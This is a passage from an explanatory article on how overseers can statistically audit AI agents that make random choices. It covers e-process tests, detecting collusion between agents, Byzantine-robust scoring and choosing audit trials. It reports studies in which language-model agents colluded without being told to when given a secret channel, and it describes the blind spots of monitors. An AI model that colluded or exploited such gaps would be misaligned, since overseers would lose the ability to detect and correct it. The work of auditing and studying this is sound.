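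Overseers can also retest only the flagged agents. If 50 honest agents fail one week, only about two or three of them will fail a second test at the same 5% level on new draws. But retesting also misses more biased agents. If each test would catch a biased agent 80% of the time, the chance that it fails both is 64%.

### Tests that an overseer can read at any time

The sample sizes above assume that the overseer decides in advance how many draws to collect and looks at the result once. Someone monitoring a running agent will want to look more often and stop when the evidence seems strong, but the usual tests then lose their guarantees (*Bayes, E-values and Testing*, 2026). With ten evenly spaced looks, each at the 5% level, the chance of flagging a fair coin at least once is about 19%. With unlimited looks, a false alarm is eventually certain (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, *Adaptive auditing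 of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, 2026).

The solution is a running score called an e-process, which works like betting against the claim that the agent is honest. The overseer starts with one unit of imaginary money. To bet that tails has a probability of 0.55, the overseer multiplies the money by 0.55/0.5 = 1.1 after each tails and by 0.45/0.5 = 0.9 after each heads. If the coin is fair, these multipliers average 1, so the bet has no expected profit. The probability that the money ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, so an alarm set at 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever flagging an honest agent, however often the overseer checks.

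To look for a bias in either direction, the overseer can put half the money on tails and half on heads. If the coin lands tails 55% of the time, the total is certain to reach 20 eventually, and takes about 750 draws on average. This is close to the 780 draws of the fixed test, although an unlucky sequence can take much longer. For 1,000 agents, raising the alarm level from 20 to 20,000 keeps the chance that any of them ever triggers a false alarm below 5%, but increases the average wait to about 2,100 draws.

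*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains that an overseer can also combine evidence from different periods by multiplying the results, without losing the guarantee. If one week's draws multiply the money by 4 and the next week's by 5, the combined multiple is 20. The overseer must place each bet before seeing the draw.

Poorly chosen bets are slow to detect bias. The bets above need 39 draws to flag a coin that always lands tails, while the fixed test needs six. Zhou and colleagues therefore adjust each bet based on the results so far. They use this method to look for groups of inputs on which an AI system performs badly, and the overseer can use earlier results to choose which group to examine next. The same approach could help detect an agent whose draws are fair overall but biased in certain situations, such as when the payment page holds real customers'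 data.

In one test, Zhou and colleagues audited a language-model system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in its worst category. Their automated auditor, which didn't know the categories, learned to concentrate on the weak ones. In simulations on science questions, an auditor that already knew where a system was weak could expose the weakness with 15 to 25 observations. But these were large failures, and a subtle bias in a coin would take far longer to detect.

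In the simulations, auditors that followed a fixed plan often missed the weakness and passed the faulty system. It was true that the system had passed that audit, but somebody could easily take that to mean it had no faults.

### When agents' choices match

Two agents' choices can match suspiciously often even when each agent's choices look fair on their own. Suppose two agents test separate web shops, and each should flip its own fair coin to choose the login or payment page. They should choose the same page half the time. The overseer can treat each round as a coin flip that lands on "same" or "different", so detecting a match rate of 55% again takes about 780 rounds.

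A high match rate can have several causes. In this table, the agents with a preference follow it 80% of the time, independently of each other.

| Cause | Each agent's share of payment choices | Match rate | What may change the match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (independent fair coins) | 50% | 50% | |
| Same seed | 50% | 100% | A separate seed for each agent |
| Both prefer the payment page | 80% | 68% | Letting software make the draws |
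| Both prefer the first page on a list, which is shuffled before each round | 50% | 68% | Shuffling each agent's list separately |
| Collusion | Any | Any | Cutting off contact between the agents |

The overseer can detect the preference for the payment page from each agent's own record. Two independent agents that choose it 80% of the time should match in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of rounds, so the preference alone would explain a 68% match rate. The preference for the first page is harder to detect because each agent chooses each page equally often overall. Colluding agents could produce the same figures. The match rate alone can't distinguish these causes, so the overseer has to change something and see whether the rate falls.

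Agents' choices are sometimes meant to depend on each other. Agents that divide up tasks by sorting random numbers never choose the same task, and agents that follow a public beacon may always make the same choice. The written specification therefore has to state which agents' choices should be independent.

Testing every pair among 1,000 agents at the 5% level would flag about 25,000 of the 499,500 pairs even if all the agents were honest. A cause that affects every agent is easier to detect in the group's total. If the agents flip independent fair coins, the number choosing the payment page typically differs from 500 by about 16. A correlation of just 0.01 between every two agents raises this to about 52. But two colluding agents would hardly affect the total.

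*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures collusion by how much it harms the group's task. It compares the result with what the same agents achieve, or could achieve, when all of them pursue the common goal. A group of agents counts as collusive if it coordinates and lowers the result by more than a set amount. For agents that randomize, the overseer would have to set this amount above the losses that bad luck alone can cause.

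Nakamura and colleagues also gave pairs of agents a secret channel to see how they would use it. Most of the 19 models showed some tendency to collude without being told to. In other cases, agents planned to collude but then often acted normally. The researchers conclude that an auditor needs to examine both what agents say to each other and what they do.

Collusion can be hard to tell apart from useful coordination. Nakamura and colleagues give an example of unprompted collusion in which an agent secretly messages its partner to claim a task and suggest that the partner take another, so they avoid duplicates. They acknowledge that the language is fairly benign. Two identical agents need to do exactly this to break symmetry, and only the secrecy makes it suspicious.

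Tests that look inside the models have a similar problem with shared causes. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) examines probes, small classifiers that look for signs of collusion in a model's internal activity. If all the colluding agents in a test were instructed to collude, a probe may be detecting the instruction rather than the collusion. The study therefore adds agents that received the same instruction and refused. Passing all these tests still does not prove that agents are honest, because rare misconduct or hidden signals can fall within the permitted variation.

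### Faults among agents whose honest answers vary

So far the overseer has known the correct probabilities, but nobody has declared any for most of what a language model writes. Berdoz and colleagues note that the classical guarantees against malicious processes apply to deterministic algorithms, and that it is unclear how they carry over to language models. If a program should always return 42, a reply of 41 reveals a fault. But two language models may answer the same question differently, and one may be wrong, even though both are honest.

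*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) distinguishes adversarial agents, which may do anything, from faulty ones, which follow the protocol but give unreliable answers. Its method protects the group from both by having each agent score its neighbors' answers and ignore the worst. This is sensible while the group is working, since a bad answer does the same damage whatever its cause. But an overseer still needs to know which kind an agent is to decide whether to repair or investigate it.

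Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, also limit the damage without identifying the culprits. Several worker agents answer a question, and several evaluators score each answer on five criteria. The system combines the evaluators' scores using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. With a single criterion, this is the ordinary median. If three honest evaluators give 82, 84 and 86 and two malicious ones give 0, the average is about 50, but the median is 82.

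Jo and Park assume that honest answers may be poor, but no more unusual than a known probability distribution predicts. This assumption is important because nobody can call an answer abnormal without knowing how honest agents vary.

In the test, one of ten workers was malicious. The evaluators included eight honest ones and a varying number of malicious ones, who gave the malicious worker full marks and everyone else zero. The system chose a correct answer with up to six malicious evaluators. With seven, it chose the malicious worker's answer, although eight of the 15 evaluators were honest.

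The honest evaluators also disagreed widely, giving one correct answer total scores from 19 to 100 out of 100. An evaluator that gives a good answer 19 looks much like a malicious one, even if it is only a poor judge. Jo and Park acknowledge that large differences between honest scores can make the system more vulnerable. Their test was fairly easy in this respect, because the malicious answers contained advertisements and altered numbers, which most evaluators marked down heavily.

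### Choosing which situations to test

An overseer who needs more evidence can run trials instead of waiting for it. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, October 2026) shows how to choose a small number of trials that add the most to existing logs from an earlier version of the agent or from human operators. The goal is to estimate how well the agent will perform on average.

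Suppose the old agent chose the login page in 99 of 100 logged runs and the payment page in one, and the new agent will choose each page half the time. The estimate for half of the new agent's work then depends on a single payment run, so an unusual result in that run would badly distort it. Li and colleagues measure this mismatch by squaring the new agent's probability for each combination of situation and action, dividing by that combination's share of the data, and adding up the results. This gives 0.5²/0.99 + 0.5²/0.01, or about 25, while perfectly matched data would give 1.

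Adding 98 trials that all use the payment page would make the data match perfectly. If the new agent made its usual choices in those trials, half would use the login page, and the mismatch would be about 1.3. In larger problems, the auditor can't go directly to a rare situation, so the method considers only trials that can reach it. It also runs in rounds, using the results of each to plan the next.

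Li and colleagues first tried this on an agent that moves around a small grid and has a true average score of 3.0. The typical error was also about 3.0 with 100 logged runs alone. Five chosen trials reduced it to 0.29, compared with 0.86 for five trials of the agent's normal behavior. In a driving simulator that used Waymo's recorded traffic, adding 50 chosen trials to 1,000 logged ones gave an error of 0.011, compared with 0.023 for 50 trials of normal driving and 0.038 for the logs alone. Choosing the trials made little difference when there were 200 of them.

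The method assumes that the auditor knows the agent's probability for every action. That is reasonable when software picks the action at random using declared probabilities, but not when a language model chooses for itself. The auditor also chooses the actions in the trials, so the trials show the effects of those actions but not whether the agent follows its declared probabilities. And because the method estimates average performance, it may miss an agent that does well on average but very rarely does something terrible. Li and colleagues leave such rare outcomes to future work.

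### An order of checks for an unusual action

An overseer who sees something odd in a log should start with the checks that need only one record, because the statistical ones may take hundreds or thousands. If the action could cause serious harm, the overseer should first suspend the agent's access, which doesn't require knowing the cause. The checks can then proceed as follows:

1. Confirm that the action happened and that nobody has altered the log.
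2. Check whether the action was on the list of permitted options. If it wasn't, go straight to looking for a fault or a motive.
3. If it was permitted, check whether the rules called for a random draw at that point, and recompute the draw from its seed or proof. If the result differs from the log, either the code is faulty or the record is false. If it matches, check who chose the seed.
4. If nobody can recompute the draw, test the agent's frequencies on new draws, with an alarm level that allows for the number of agents and the number of looks.
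5. If several agents behave alike, look for a shared seed, prompt or bias before suspecting collusion. Change one of these at a time and see whether the similarity disappears.
6. If it remains, examine the agents' messages and what they stood to gain, and run trials in the situations where the logs are thin.
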